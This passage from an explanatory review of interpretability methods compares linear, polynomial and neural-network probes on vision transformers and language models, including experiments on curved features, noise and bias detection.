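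The researchers then tested six vision transformers on drawings of four people and two animals. A linear probe recovered the figures' positions from the activations of one of these models, DINOv3-B/16, with an R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same network before training. Twelve position variables can't explain all the variation in the activations, so the researchers also calculated the most that any 12 linear directions could explain. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of this maximum and the untrained network reached 5%. Larger versions of DINOv3 gave more accurate probes but a lower reverse R².

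In another test, the probe was trained on one drawing style and applied to the other, this time using activations averaged over the image. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. So training gives the network directions for position that partly carry over to another style, and the untrained network mostly lacks these.

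Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse R² doesn't measure curvature. For example, let z be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the activation be (z, 5z²). The activation follows a smooth curve, z determines it completely, and its first coordinate is exactly z. But a linear prediction of the activation from z explains only 13% of the variance, because z² is uncorrelated with z. A low score can therefore mean that the activations follow a curve that represents the variable faithfully, or that they contain a lot of unrelated information. DINOv3 also has to represent colours, shapes and the directions people face, so a modest score for position is unsurprising. The weekday would score far lower in a language model, even if the seven days formed a perfect circle.

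### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

If linear probes are too limited for some curved features, researchers need a principled way to choose a richer family of probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) starts from two models that always give identical outputs. Under mild conditions, the two models' final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map, h → Ah + b. If a probe can decode a property from one model, a probe from the same family should then be able to decode it from the other.

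Lee and Kondor also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. They prove that the only families meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree 1 case. Gaussian bumps at fixed places don't meet both requirements, because stretching the space turns round bumps into elongated ones that aren't in the family.

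The theorem covers only sets of weighted sums of fixed functions, so it doesn't rule out neural-network probes. A network probe stays in the same family after an affine change of coordinates because its first layer can absorb the map. The argument about identical outputs is exact only at the final layer, whereas most probing uses earlier layers.

A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most 2d times around a circle. Going around the week, the label "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" switches on or off six times, so a probe needs a cubic polynomial to read it. Lee and Kondor tested labels that alternate across 2N points on a circle, for N from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree N were at least 98% accurate.

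The number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree of the polynomial. A full quadratic in 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor therefore also use low-rank quadratics, whose simplest quadratic term is a product of two linear readings, (a·h)(b·h). They tested these on predicting whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on a product because singular must go with singular and plural with plural. The inputs were 60 scores from linear probes on the two words, and the table shows the AUC.

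| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse than the single product on new data. Probes applied to the two words' raw activations did worse still, 20 to 32 points below the single product. This is good evidence that a small, well-chosen non-linearity helps when a property combines two features. But grammatical number could still be a flat direction at each word, so the result isn't evidence of a curved feature.

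### Noise and small samples

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, provide the main evidence against non-linear probes. They begin with a reason to expect such probes to win. On a sphere of radius R, two classes at distance r along the surface are only

2R sin(r/2R)

apart in a straight line. This is never more than 2R, so a linear probe's accuracy has a ceiling that a probe able to measure distance along the surface might exceed.

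In one experiment, two classes were placed on spheres, with noise added in every direction, including off the surface. On the most curved sphere, neither a kernel classifier nor a small neural network did better than the linear probe. Even a classifier given the true sphere and exact distances along it came within 0.002 of the linear probe's AUC. Off-surface noise destroys the information about position that such a classifier needs.

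However, a non-linear probe can do little better than a linear one in this design. For two round clusters with equal spread, the best possible boundary is the flat one halfway between them, whatever surface their centres lie on. The experiment is good evidence that curvature alone doesn't make a non-linear probe useful, but it doesn't cover labels that alternate along a curve, where a linear probe fails even without noise.

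Hai and Li also compared the probes on real activations from BERT, Qwen 2.5 7B and four sizes of GPT-2. The labels were demographic contrasts such as man and woman. Each of the 72 settings had 300 sentences, of which 10%, 30% or all mentioned the attribute. They counted a result as a detection if it beat chance on a test calibrated on pure noise.

| Probe | Detections out of 72 | Median change in AUC from linear |
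|---|---|---|
| Linear | 69 | – |
| Kernel classifier | 46 | −0.068 |
| Neural network | 53 | −0.015 |

The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the kernel classifier never did. But there was little room for improvement. The linear probe was already almost perfect when every sentence mentioned the attribute. When only 30% did, the rest had random labels, so by Hai and Li's calculation no probe could average above about 0.755. Linear probes reached 0.67 to 0.73 on samples of this size. Nothing suggests that these yes-or-no attributes lie on curves. The losses therefore measure how much flexibility lowers a probe's score when there are 300 examples and little or no curved structure to find.

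### When a curved probe is worth its data

For days arranged on a circle, the simplest curved probe is mostly linear. It uses two linear regressions to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle, then computes the angle from their outputs. This takes two weight vectors and gives positions between days as well as the nearest day. A field of linear probes needs examples at many values but no prior knowledge of the shape. If interpolation works well, the field can also cover values without examples.

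A fully non-linear probe is worth trying when linear probes fall clearly short and there is a specific reason to expect it to help, such as a label that alternates along the curve or depends on a product of features. Hai and Li give similar advice. Three of the four settings where their neural network helped were on BERT, whose linear probes were furthest below the calculated maximum, and the largest gain was 0.035. The maximum is unknown in most tasks, but one can fit both kinds of probe to increasingly large samples. If the non-linear probe still does worse on held-out data and the gap isn't shrinking, more flexibility is unlikely to help.

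### Decoding and causal use

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so a more accurate probe is not better evidence of use. A linear probe recovered the positions of people with an R² of 0.41 from Kutluozen and colleagues' untrained vision transformer, which had never learned to use them. Hai and Li could perfectly decode whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female from sentences that mention no gender. However, there were only 16 occupations, and the same ones apparently appeared in training and test sentences, so the probe may just have learned to recognise 16 words. Their stronger result is that a probe trained only on explicit gender words also classified these sentences, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. Even this shows only that the representations of explicit and stereotypical gender overlap, not that they affect what the model writes.

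Failure to steer with a probe is equally weak evidence that the model ignores the feature. In the example with correlated noise, even if the later layers depended entirely on the first coordinate, pushing along the probe would still move the activation away from natural ones. A fairer test is to write a new value into the feature's subspace, as Engels and colleagues did with days and months. A probe could presumably also read the day easily in GPT-2, which has the circle but gets most weekday questions wrong.
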